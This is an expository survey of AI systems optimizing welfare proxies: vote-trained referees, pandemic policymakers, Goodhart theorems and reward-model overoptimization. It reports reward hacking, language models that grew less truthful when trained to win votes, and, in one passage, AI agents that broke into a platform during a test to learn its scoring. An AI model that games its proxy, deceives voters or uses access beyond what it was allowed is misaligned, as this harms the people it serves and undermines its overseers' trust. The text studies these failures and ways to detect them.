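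### Fairness, self-interest and understanding

Votes are an appealing proxy for welfare partly because people can vote for a fair policy even if a formula omits fairness. Players in the investment game did this only to a limited extent. Their answers to questions after the vote showed that which referee they thought would be better for them personally was by far the best predictor of their choice, though their judgements about fairness and about how everyone would do also mattered.

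People vote on both what they think is good for them and what they think is right, so even a vote for fairness isn't always evidence about the voter's own wellbeing. A head player who votes for a generous rule on principle may be giving up something they would have enjoyed.

Players' explanations of their votes may not be reliable either. They rated the AI's rule as more transparent and predictable than equal division, even though equal division is about as predictable as a rule can be. Perhaps they liked the AI's rule and so rated it highly on every quality.

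A later experiment shows more clearly how approval can differ from income. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained an AI to maximize players' total earnings instead of their votes. The AI handed out units from a common pool to four players, who each chose how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grew by 40%, but the pool could hold at most 200. The AI learned to cut off selfish players for a few rounds and then win them back with a generous offer. In the first test, players earned about 150% more under the AI than under the best of three simple rules.

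The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitated it. In this version,

share of the pool divided equally = (units in the pool / 200)^22,

and the rest goes to players in proportion to what they returned in the previous round. When the pool is 90% full, only about a tenth of it is divided equally. At 97%, about half is.

In a final comparison, with 80 groups under each referee, a retrained AI produced higher total earnings than the simple rule but divided them less equally. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand than the AI, and were more eager to play with it again. An AI that maximized their approval would probably have chosen a different policy from one that maximized their income.

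It is hard to say which policy would have been better for the players. If people are better off living under rules they understand and consider fair, their approval of the simple rule reflects a benefit that total earnings leave out. But each group rated only the referee it had played with, and the researchers had explained how the simple rule worked while telling the AI's players only that it was designed to earn everyone as much as possible. Some of the approval may therefore have come from the explanation, and a planner could win that kind of approval by writing better explanations.

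Newer work also studies AI systems that allocate shared resources, though the goal isn't always to win votes. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) examines whether a planner can sustain cooperation when people exchange resources only within a local network.

### Votes that an AI could win by campaigning

The original AI could raise its vote only by changing how it divided the fund. It could not talk to the players, choose who voted or pick its opponent. The same rule won 66% of the vote against equal division and 55% against the liberal egalitarian rule, so the choice of opponent can matter a great deal. The players were also unusually well informed, because they had played under both policies for ten rounds and had seen what everyone contributed and received. In a real election, voters usually compare a government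 they know with promises they can't test.

Language models can compete for votes by making such promises. In one version of the LLM Economist, Karten and colleagues let simulated workers decide each year whether to keep or replace their tax planner, and the candidates wrote platforms to persuade them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the effects of training models to persuade. Two small models wrote campaign statements based on candidates' biographies. Twenty simulated voters with different personalities compared pairs of statements, and the researchers trained the models on the winning statements.

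After the more effective kind of training, one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, won about 55% of comparisons with its untrained version. The share of its statements containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%, and the share with populist rhetoric rose from 23% to 25%, even though it was instructed to be truthful. The other model showed a similar pattern.

Disinformation can't explain most of the gain in votes. Even if every additional misleading statement had won all its votes instead of half, that would have added less than one percentage point. The rest must have come mainly from other changes in the writing. But honest charm would have done no more for voters' welfare than lies, because the candidates' biographies had not changed and voters would have got the same representative.

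In this experiment, language models served as both the voters and the judge that looked for disinformation. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, and 56% of those people's choices favoured the trained model. Their results show that training for votes can make a model less truthful, but they don't show how many real voters the model would win over.

People could also manipulate the AI. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know a planner will be trained on their behaviour may act differently to influence the final policy. Voting truthfully was the best strategy in the original game, but only because of how the researchers used votes to choose a referee. People who expected their votes to shape later policies could have a reason to vote differently.

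Persuasion isn't always a problem, since people often vote better after hearing a good argument. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to calling the DeepMind method democratic, because democracy also involves leadership, organized groups and deliberation, in which people may change their minds. The players of the investment game couldn't deliberate before voting. Tacchetti and colleagues accept that training on votes leaves this out, and hope that language models can help people reach agreement by discussing policies. But if the model that runs the discussion is also trained to win votes, its training would reward it for steering people towards its own policy.

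## A simulated pandemic: an AI policymaker with one cost left out

Players in the investment game could vote against a policy for reasons its designers hadn't thought of. A planner trained on a formula gets no such correction, so it needs a test on a second score that isn't used in its training. Few builders of tax planners ran such a test. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports one on an AI policymaker managing a simulated COVID-19 outbreak. The paper was the first systematic study of reward hacking, which happens when a system scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective.

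### A town with five levels of restriction

Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) built the simulator for *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*. Their standard town has 1,000 people and room for ten critically ill patients in hospital. People move between homes, workplaces, schools and shops and meet some of the others there. A healthy person's chance of catching the virus on a given day is

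chance = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …,

with one factor for each contact with an infected person. The number a is how easily that person spreads the virus. If it is 0.03 for everyone, ten such contacts in a day give a 26% chance of infection. Kompella and colleagues chose 0.03 as the average because simulated deaths then peaked after about 30 days, as they had in Sweden. Pan and colleagues describe the population, hospitals and infection rate in their version as based on data from Austin, Texas.

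Restrictions run from level 0 (none) to level 4 (the strictest). Each day the policymaker raises the level, lowers it or leaves it alone. It sees hospital numbers and the results of imperfect tests, but not the true number of infections. With no restrictions, everyone in the standard town catches the virus, and far more people become critically ill than the hospital can take.

The proxy in Pan and colleagues' main test penalizes infections and strict restrictions, which stand for damage to health and to the economy. The true objective also penalizes political cost. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), who later used the same simulation in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, give the weights:

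proxy penalty = 10 × infections + 0.1 × level of restriction + 0.01 × changes of level,

true penalty = proxy penalty + 10 × political cost.

The terms are on different scales, so the weights alone don't show which term matters most. Pan and colleagues use "political cost" to mean the unrest that a government may provoke if it restricts people's lives when they see no sign of an outbreak.

### Early lockdowns and a sudden shift

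Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes to minimize the proxy penalty, then scored them on the true objective. The smaller networks imposed restrictions late. The larger ones acted while intensive care units were still nearly empty, which stopped the outbreak when it was small and kept both intensive care use and the average level of restriction low. This policy scored very well on the proxy, but it meant strict rules when the public saw little reason for them, and the larger networks did worse on the true objective.

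At a certain network size, the proxy score rose sharply and the true score dropped abruptly, because the network had switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks and extended the trend would not have predicted the drop.

Better information had a similar but weaker effect. When the town tested more people at random, the policymaker did about as well on the proxy and slightly worse on the true objective.

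Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true score. They measured how differently each new policy would act from a small network that they knew behaved acceptably, given the same situations. In the pandemic simulation, they had seven acceptable policies and six bad ones. Of the 42 possible pairs of one acceptable and one bad policy, the best of the three detectors they report rated the bad policy as more suspicious in 37, but another did so in only 19, slightly worse than guessing. Each detector did poorly on at least one of the five tasks, so a designer would have had to know in advance which one to trust.

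### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies across four simulations, including the pandemic one. They sorted the flaws into three kinds. These are easiest to see in the traffic simulation, where an AI drives some of the cars on a busy road.

A proxy has the wrong weights if it includes the right things but gives some too much or too little importance. For example, a city may want short commutes and little acceleration, because accelerating wastes fuel, but penalize acceleration too lightly. A proxy has the wrong concept if it uses a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. Pan and colleagues call this kind "ontological". It has the wrong scope if it covers only some places or times. A city that measures speed only on its highways may push congestion into side streets.

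| Simulation | Error | Flaw in the proxy | Did larger networks do worse on the true objective? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
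| Pandemic | Weights | Penalizes damage to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Concept | Leaves out political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Video game | Weights | Penalizes jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Video game | Concept | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Concept | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to harm, and four of those produced a sudden shift. The clearest case is average speed. Smaller networks let their car merge from a slip road onto the highway, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway didn't have to slow down, but the people stuck behind the stopped car never got to work.

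Proxies with wrong weights did harm in one case out of four, and those with wrong concepts did harm in three out of four. This fits the idea that even a small penalty offers some protection while a missing one offers none, but nine hand-picked examples can't establish a rate. The categories also overlap, since leaving out political cost is the same as giving it a weight of zero. A "no" in the table refers only to larger networks. In the video game, training a network for longer on the proxy with the wrong weights eventually lowered the true score, after both scores had first improved.

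These proxies were not obviously bad. When Pan and colleagues ran each trained network 30 times, runs that scored well on the proxy usually scored well on the true objective too. Only one proxy, average speed, correlated negatively with its true objective. But a positive correlation doesn't rule out harm, because it compares runs of the same policy. A run in which the virus happens to spread slowly will score well on both measures, even if the policy is worse on average than the one it replaced.

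### Defining a proxy by ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* on this kind of correlation. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track their goal under the behaviour the designers have in mind, which the paper calls the base policy. In the pandemic simulation, the base policy is a network trained to imitate a mixture of hand-written and real government strategies. Kompella and colleagues had prepared these strategies for comparison, including simplified versions of Sweden's and Italy's.

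A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a positive correlation r with the true score across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets a lower true score than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes absurd proxies, such as the true score multiplied by −1. A mediocre policy isn't reward hacking as long as it does at least as well as existing practice. Pan and colleagues had compared large networks with small ones, but a government considering an AI policymaker would want to compare the AI's policy with its own current one.

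Under this definition, the proxy and the true score can differ by any amount in situations that ordinary behaviour never produces. A powerful optimizer is likely to end up in those situations, so Laidlaw and colleagues worked out how far a policy can depart from ordinary behaviour before the correlation no longer offers protection.

### A guaranteed minimum for the true score

Their bound measures each score in standard deviations (σ) under the base policy. For any new policy,

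gain in true score / σ_true ≥ (1 / r) × [gain in proxy / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The guaranteed gain in the true score is the gain in the proxy minus a deduction, all divided by r. The deduction is larger when the new policy spends its time in unfamiliar situations, and smaller when the correlation is strong. Unfamiliarity is measured by χ² (chi-squared):

χ² = average of (frequency under the new policy / frequency under the base policy) − 1.

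The average is over whatever happens under the new policy. Suppose that days with strict rules and quiet hospitals make up 1% of all days under ordinary governments and 20% under the AI, while every other kind of day becomes rarer in proportion. Then χ² is about 3.6, and if r is 0.8, the deduction is about 1.15. A policy that improves the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations is guaranteed to improve the true score by at least (1.5 − 1.15) / 0.8, or about 0.44. A policy that improves the proxy by only 1 standard deviation is not guaranteed to improve the true score.

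The bound applies only to policies that stay within the situations and actions the base policy sometimes produces. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which some policy would improve both scores but no policy has a guaranteed gain. Still, keeping the base policy makes both sides of the formula zero, so a planner that maximizes the right-hand side should never do worse than existing practice.

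In practice, the planner maximizes

proxy − λ × √χ², where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²).

Designers can't calculate r without the true score, so they have to guess how strong the penalty λ should be. They also can't count how often every possible situation occurs, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The more confidently the network can do this, the more unfamiliar the new policy's behaviour is.

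### Unfamiliar situations and unfamiliar actions

Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but they apply it to actions, penalizing replies that the original model would have been unlikely to give. The two approaches are equivalent for a single reply to a single question, but they differ when an action affects later situations.

Suppose an ordinary government has a 0.1% chance each day of imposing a lockdown that it will never lift, and an AI has a 1% chance. On any given day the two would almost always act alike, so a penalty on unfamiliar actions would be small. But after 100 days the government has a 10% chance of being in permanent lockdown and the AI has a 63% chance. A penalty on unfamiliar situations would reflect that difference. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in the diabetes simulation, where giving slightly less insulin each time eventually pushed the patient's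 blood sugar far outside the healthy range. They also proved that no penalty of the usual kind on actions alone can guarantee an improvement, because for any such penalty there is some environment in which the penalized score goes up while the true score goes down.

The pandemic results agree with the theory on this point. The scores below measure the true objective, which includes political cost. Each score is the median of five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better.

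| How the policymaker learned | True score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true objective | −2.65 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty on unfamiliar situations (best version) | −10.24 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty on unfamiliar actions (best version) | −12.20 |
| Imitated existing strategies (base policy) | −12.26 |
| Trained on the proxy, with no penalty | −29.57 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty did much worse than existing practice. With a weak penalty on actions, the policymaker still did harm, and with one strong enough to prevent harm, it did no better than the base policy. The penalty on situations improved results, but only by about a fifth as much as training on the true objective did.

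The figure of −10.24 also somewhat overstates how well the penalty would work in practice. It is the best result from 14 penalty strengths, and Laidlaw and colleagues chose it by looking at the true score, which a real government couldn't do. The exact strength mattered little above a threshold. All seven strengths from 0.012 to 1.2 scored between −10.2 and −11.1, better than the base policy. But at 0.006 the score was −58, worse than with no penalty at all, so a designer who has to guess should choose a high strength.

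That best version also used a different formula, KL divergence, to measure unfamiliarity. The bound doesn't cover KL divergence, which penalizes very unusual situations less severely than χ² does. With χ² and the strengths that the theory suggests for most correlations, penalizing situations alone scored about −10.7. Penalizing situations and actions together did no better than the base policy at those strengths. The bound strictly requires this joint penalty unless the scores depend only on the situation. The theory was a good guide to the general method, but not to which version would work best.

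### Later tests of the method

Liu and colleagues re-examined the method in the same simulations and found that the original code had barely trained the second network. In the traffic simulation, the network's error stayed at about 1.4, no better than guessing, although Laidlaw and colleagues had checked the network in the diabetes simulation and found it accurate. Training the network properly made the method more reliable, so the original results may understate how well the method can work.

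They also proposed a more cautious method. Instead of trusting one proxy, their planner prepares for the worst true objective that is still consistent with the correlation. If G is the gain in the proxy in standard deviations, the gain in that worst case is

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

With the numbers from the earlier example, this guarantees a gain of 0.49 instead of 0.44. Liu and colleagues then scored each policy on 1,000 possible true objectives at every level of correlation they tested. In the pandemic and traffic simulations, their method had the highest average score and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. This matters for welfare because a government doesn't know which of many possible objectives is the true one.

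*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether any penalty strength could make a planner prefer the best policy, and its results are less encouraging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe policy scores 10 on the proxy, the best policy scores 12, and a harmful one scores 20. The best policy is 4 units more unfamiliar than the safe one, and the harmful policy is 8 units more. The penalty per unit must be below 0.5 to rank the best policy above the safe one, but above 2 to rank it above the harmful one. The penalty lowers the score of any unfamiliar policy, good or bad, and here no strength meets both conditions. In many of the training runs on small grid worlds, no penalty strength made the planner prefer the best policy.

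Liu and colleagues varied the correlation and the training of the second network, but not the size of the policymaker, so their tests provide little evidence about sudden shifts. The original networks were also tiny. Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic policymaker had two layers of 128 units, while some of the newer tax planners are language models with billions of parameters. A language model might use information about past epidemics and politics to predict public anger that the formula omits, but if its training rewarded only the proxy, it would have no incentive to avoid that anger.

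### Does political cost belong in welfare?

The larger networks' pandemic policy did harm only if political cost counts. Without that cost, the true objective is the same as the proxy, and their policy scored better on the proxy. It kept people out of intensive care with fewer restrictions on average. Many epidemiologists would call that good government. Kompella and colleagues, whose original score had no political cost, presented their trained policymaker as a success because it outperformed their best hand-written strategy.

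There are good reasons to count some of what Pan and colleagues call political cost. Riots hurt people, and a shopkeeper who has to close when nobody seems to be ill may resent it. A hedonist would count the resentment, and a desire theorist would count the shopkeeper's unmet wish to stay open. People who think a rule is pointless may also stop obeying it, including later, when it matters more. The simulator gives each person a probability of ignoring the rules, but Kompella and colleagues don't say that this probability rises when the rules seem unjustified. A separate penalty for political cost can stand in for that missing effect.

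But political cost can also mean a government's loss of popularity, which does not in itself reduce the public's wellbeing. A planner that gave it a lot of weight would wait until hospitals were filling up, because restrictions are easier to defend then. More people would become ill, and the restrictions might have to last longer. If voters would later have approved of the government acting early, the penalty reflects a temporary misunderstanding. Publishing the infection forecasts might be better than delaying the restrictions.

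What counts as harm in the diabetes simulation depends on which score researchers treat as the true objective. Pan and colleagues trained networks to reduce the patient's health risk, but made the cost of treatment the true objective, with a patient in mind who can't afford much insulin. The larger networks prevented more dangerous episodes but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose, even after counting savings of $1,350 for each avoided emergency visit, and the researchers recorded this as harm. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with cost as the proxy and health as the true objective, and found that unrestrained optimization was disastrous for health.

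Both experiments are good evidence that an optimizer will sacrifice what its score leaves out. Neither can show that the patient or the town ended up worse off overall, because that depends on how much the omitted factor matters to the people it affects. The penalty on unfamiliar situations doesn't resolve this uncertainty. Governments have rarely imposed strict rules while hospitals had few patients, so the penalty discourages doing so whether it would be a political disaster or the best way to stop an epidemic.

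## What the cases share, and when optimizing a proxy turns harmful

The table compares the seven cases. Its fourth column shows which of the three questions about welfare numbers revealed the problem: whether the number leaves something out (omission), whether it rises without any real change (false gains), or whether it can be raised by changing the people it measures (changed people).

| Proxy | Who pushed it | What it left out | Trouble | How people noticed | What it was still good for |
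|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | Chinese officials, autocratic governments | Unpaid care, leisure, pollution, distribution | Omission, false gains | Tax receipts, night-time lights, residents' complaints | Comparing countries with very different incomes |
| Life satisfaction | Hardly anyone so far | People the survey does not reach | False gains, changed people | Survey experiments, with no confirmed harm from a government target | Showing what makes people more or less satisfied |
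| Human Development Index | Hardly anyone, though governments chased the similar Doing Business ranking | Inequality, what pupils learn, freedom, loneliness | Omission | Arithmetic on the formula | Ranking countries roughly, as a rival to GDP |
| Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" | Ranking software, publishers, political parties | Whether an interaction did anyone any good | Omission, possibly changed people | User surveys, staff research, publishers' complaints | Finding posts from close friends |
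| Equality × productivity | An AI tax planner in a simulation | Workers' effort | Omission | Arithmetic only, since a test with real players found no harm | Comparing taxes that lead to similar effort |
| Majority votes | An AI referee in a laboratory game | How much each person gains or loses | Omission, and changed people once models campaign | Votes broken down by group, tests of campaigning models | Registering concerns that designers had not foreseen |
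| Penalty for infections and restrictions | An AI policymaker in a simulation | Political cost | Omission | A second score kept out of training | Controlling an outbreak with fewer restrictions |

When people found harm, they found it through a second source of information, such as tax receipts or user surveys, rather than by watching the proxy. For the HDI and most of the tax planners, nobody had a second source, so the case against the proxy rests on arithmetic about what an optimizer would do, not on observed harm.

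Life satisfaction and the HDI have the fewest known problems, but they have also been under the least optimization pressure. The Doing Business index, a similar measure, was under much more and was discontinued as a result.

### Falsifying, neglecting and changing people

An official who invents an investment figure makes the statistics less accurate, but the false figure doesn't by itself change anyone's life. The harm comes later, if the government relies on the figure to decide which regions need help. Auditors can catch the fraud when an independent record exists.

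An audit would have found nothing wrong with the pandemic policymaker, because its score was accurate and it did badly only on something the score left out. To catch this kind of neglect, someone has to suspect what is missing and then measure it.

Changes to people themselves can be even harder to detect, because people may sincerely approve of the result. Students who wished TikTok did not exist could at least say so, but X users whose opinions had shifted under its ranking had no obvious reason to complain, because they now held those opinions.

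Which of these an optimizer does depends largely on what it can access. Chinese officials supplied the figures for the accounts, so they could falsify those figures. The simulated planners could set only taxes or restrictions while a program computed their scores, so they could neglect things but not falsify the scores. Ranking software chooses what people see, so it can change the people themselves. An AI system that ran a ministry might have all three kinds of access. In August 2026 the evaluation organization METR reported that AI agents that had broken into another company's platform during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

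### Why uncounted goods fall to their minimum

Most of the mathematics of proxy failure concerns neglect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of features that people care about. Their model makes five assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each feature, other things being equal.
- Resources are limited, and reducing any feature frees resources for the others.
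- Each feature has a lowest possible level.
- The proxy counts only some of the features, and it rises with each one it counts.
- The planner keeps raising the proxy until it can go no higher.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible level. If an uncounted feature were still above its minimum, the planner could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted feature and raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

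Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a social network company that cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of its community. True value is the sum of these four features, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The company finds diversity and wellbeing hard to measure, so its software maximizes only revenue and engagement. The table tracks such a system from an invented starting point, assuming that no feature can fall below zero and that the software treats revenue and engagement alike, and diversity and wellbeing alike.

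| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the software improves the network even though it cuts diversity and wellbeing, because the network started with too little of the two features its proxy counts. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, true value ended below its starting level whichever two features the proxy counted.

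Neth points out that a feature can also be one person's wellbeing. The theorem then applies to people whom a survey misses, such as many South Asian labourers in the United Arab Emirates. A planner that maximized the survey result would treat anything spent on those labourers as a resource it could use elsewhere.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that reducing any feature frees resources. That assumption fails when an uncounted good helps to produce a counted one. A planner that maximized GDP would keep workers reasonably healthy, although health is not part of GDP, because sick people produce less. But this incentive protects people only while the planner needs their labour. It would no longer protect them in Restrepo's model, where computers can do all economically valuable work.

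### How low is the minimum?

The first theorem does not show that the final state is bad, since the lowest possible level of an uncounted feature might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that if a condition called *compactness* holds, then for any uncounted feature and any level of true value, however terrible, there is a minimum for that feature low enough that maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true value down to that level or below.

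Compactness means that the feasible states with at least a given value always form a closed region of limited size. Roughly, gains in one feature cannot make up for unlimited losses in another.

One of Neth's two objections is that, under the theorem, disaster follows only if the minimum is low enough, and the real minimum may not be. In his example of happiness and beauty, the planner leaves a poor world slightly better off because beauty cannot fall below zero. Some real minimums are equally mild, since a city cannot have fewer than zero art galleries. It is much less clear that there is such a mild limit to how much pain a person can suffer.

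His other objection is that compactness excludes every value function with a worst possible level. With such a function, every state that the available resources allow is at least as good as that level. The condition ignores the minimums, and without them these states go on without end, because giving up more of something never uses up resources. The region is therefore unlimited and the condition fails. Yet proxies can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get. When Neth compresses the values in his example into a range from 0 to 1, compactness fails but the planner makes the same mistake as before.

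He proposes two replacements:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state with the highest true value, at least one uncounted feature is above its minimum.
- *Actual Balance*: some uncounted feature is above its minimum today, and every affordable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's.

A planner that fully maximizes the proxy will miss the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and will leave things worse than they began if Actual Balance holds. The social network meets both conditions. Its best state has 5 units of each feature, and with community wellbeing at zero, the other three features can add up to at most 17.32, which is less than the starting value of 18. If all four features had started at 3, for a total of 12, Actual Balance would not have held, and maximizing the proxy would have raised true value to 14.14.

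So the same proxy can be dangerous where life is already fairly good but useful where it is not. The HDI, for example, might be useful in a very poor country.

Neth's conditions also require less information about value. For Actual Balance, people only need to be able to rank states from better to worse, and the ranking can have some gaps. This helps with social welfare, since nobody has settled what units to measure it in.

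He also measures the loss from maximizing a proxy in two ways. The *ideal proxy loss* is the best possible value minus the value after maximizing the proxy, which for the social network is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. The *actual proxy loss* is the starting value minus the value after maximizing the proxy, or 18 − 14.14 = 3.86. The company should pay to learn to measure and maximize all four features if it can do so for less than 5.86.

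Both theorems describe where optimization ends up if it continues long enough, but not how long that takes. Neth acknowledges that the model also leaves out uncertainty and rival agents. Nor does it cover proxies that count the right things but give them the wrong weights, as the HDI does with schooling.

### Extreme errors and extreme successes

Even a proxy that omits nothing can fail when it is optimized hard, because it contains errors. Suppose a planner scores each possible policy as its true benefit plus an error. One policy in 100 has a true benefit of 10 points, and the rest have none. Independently, one in 1,000 has an accounting error that adds 100 points.

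A policy chosen at random brings an average benefit of 0.1 points. One chosen from those that score at least 10 brings an average of 9.1, so moderate selection works very well. But only policies with the accounting error can score 100 or more. If the planner requires a score that high, the average benefit falls back to 0.1, the same as with no selection.

The result would be different if very large benefits were more common than very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved this for several kinds of distribution in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. The result depends on how quickly extreme values become rare in a distribution's *tail*. They become rare very quickly in a bell curve, but in a power law, a typical heavy-tailed distribution, an error twice as large as another might be only six times as rare, however large the smaller error is.

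They mostly assumed that errors are unrelated to true benefit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped this assumption. The table combines their results. In the last two rows, errors depend on true benefit.

| True benefit | Error | What happens to true benefit as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
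| Bell curve | Bell curve | It keeps rising |
| Limited range | Exponential (a fairly thin tail) | It rises, then levels off |
| Limited range | Power law | It rises, then falls back to the level of a blind choice |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | It keeps rising, and the score becomes an almost perfect guide |
| Exponential | Heavy tail, with larger errors when benefit is low | It falls to its minimum |
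| No limit on how bad it can be | Heaviest tail when benefit is worst | It falls without limit |

In the fifth case, doubling the required score cuts the expected benefit to a quarter under one typical setting. The benefit falls faster when the tail is thinner, to an eighth under the next setting. Thin tails therefore offer little protection when the worst options also have the largest errors. Government statistics may well have this pattern, because an official whose district is doing badly has more reason to invent growth than one whose district is thriving.

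For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective a planner should be:

smallest safe share of options = √(1 / ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between the score and the true benefit. A correlation of 0.9 justifies choosing only from the top 48%, and 0.99 from the top 14%. Choosing from the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. GDP's correlation of 0.98 with Jones and Klenow's welfare measure would justify choosing from the top 20%. That figure compares 13 countries, not possible policies, so it is only an illustration, but a planner that picked the best of a million policies would be far more selective than any of these limits.

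Feedback between software and people may be one source of heavy-tailed errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user comes to like whatever it shows. The proxy differed from the true objective only in underestimating how quickly the user's taste would shift. Across 100,000 versions of the software, the proxy score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the best proxy score scored 986 on the true objective, while another version scored 56,539. They present this as suggestive, not as proof that real systems behave this way.

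Heavy tails can also defeat the KL divergence penalty that developers use to keep a chatbot close to its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a system can raise its average score without limit by behaving normally almost all the time and very occasionally doing something that the score hugely overrates. It can do this with almost no penalty and no gain in true value.

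They also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two reward models, which are language models trained to predict which answers people will prefer. They scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 chatbot responses, and also searched for texts with unusually high scores but found nothing extreme. The tails seemed to be thin. If the errors were also unrelated to quality, optimizing these scores more strongly should keep helping, but earlier experiments had shown that it often does not.

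### The curve that rises and falls

The best-known of these experiments is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers needed a true objective that they could compute as often as they liked, so they used a large reward model to stand in for the public. They had it label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs and trained smaller models to predict those labels. They then optimized a chatbot's answers against the small models and checked the results with the large one.

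They used two methods. One was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. With both, the true score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. These formulas fitted the true score:

best of n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far the answers have moved from the original chatbot's. The size of the early gains depends on α, and how quickly they disappear depends on β. Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. Under the first formula, the true score peaks at 0.8 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls back to zero when d is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million answers.

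Gao and colleagues worked out the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they tested up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave a higher peak. They attributed most of the decline to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, which is extremal Goodhart. This is compatible with the suggestion by Kwa and colleagues that the errors depend on quality, because text that exploits a flaw in the proxy may also be bad text.

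Later studies have found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model learned to answer medical questions by scoring well on lists of grading criteria. Its true score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps, then declined, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%.

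The true score does not always rise before it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions whose accuracy on a small test fell from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, while its proxy score improved. Its answers also became longer, with more legal jargon and citations. An imperfect proxy can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. It also cites work showing that the true score can improve steadily, or fall first and then recover.

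The newest measurements show how slowly better information helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true objective, and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in the true score is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M),

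where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the optimizer may use. Optimizing harder than log M therefore gains nothing and risks harm. In the simplest version of the theory, 500 times as much data raises the greatest possible gain by only about 40%.

The best true scores they observed followed this curve closely. An ordinary logarithm fitted almost as well in several tests, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that each increase in data helps less than the last. If surveys of citizens work the same way, a government would need far more of them to justify optimizing slightly harder.

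### From reward models to governments

In all these experiments, the true objective was another model's judgement, a set of grading criteria or a correct answer. None of them measured anyone's wellbeing, so a government cannot use their curves to decide when to stop optimizing a proxy.

The result on tails may carry over better, because it concerns only a score and its errors. Reported growth probably has heavy-tailed errors. Real economies rarely grow by 20% in a year, but a false entry in the accounts can be any size, so a spectacular figure is more likely to be an error than real growth. Auditors reduce this risk by looking hardest at implausible figures, which gives falsifiers a reason to keep their figures plausible.

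The theorems on omission are harder to apply because they describe one planner that controls everything and never stops. Real governments consist of ministries with different targets, and they face courts, elections and a hostile press. Neth accepts that events outside a planner's control might keep uncounted features above their minimum, but thinks it unwise to rely on this.

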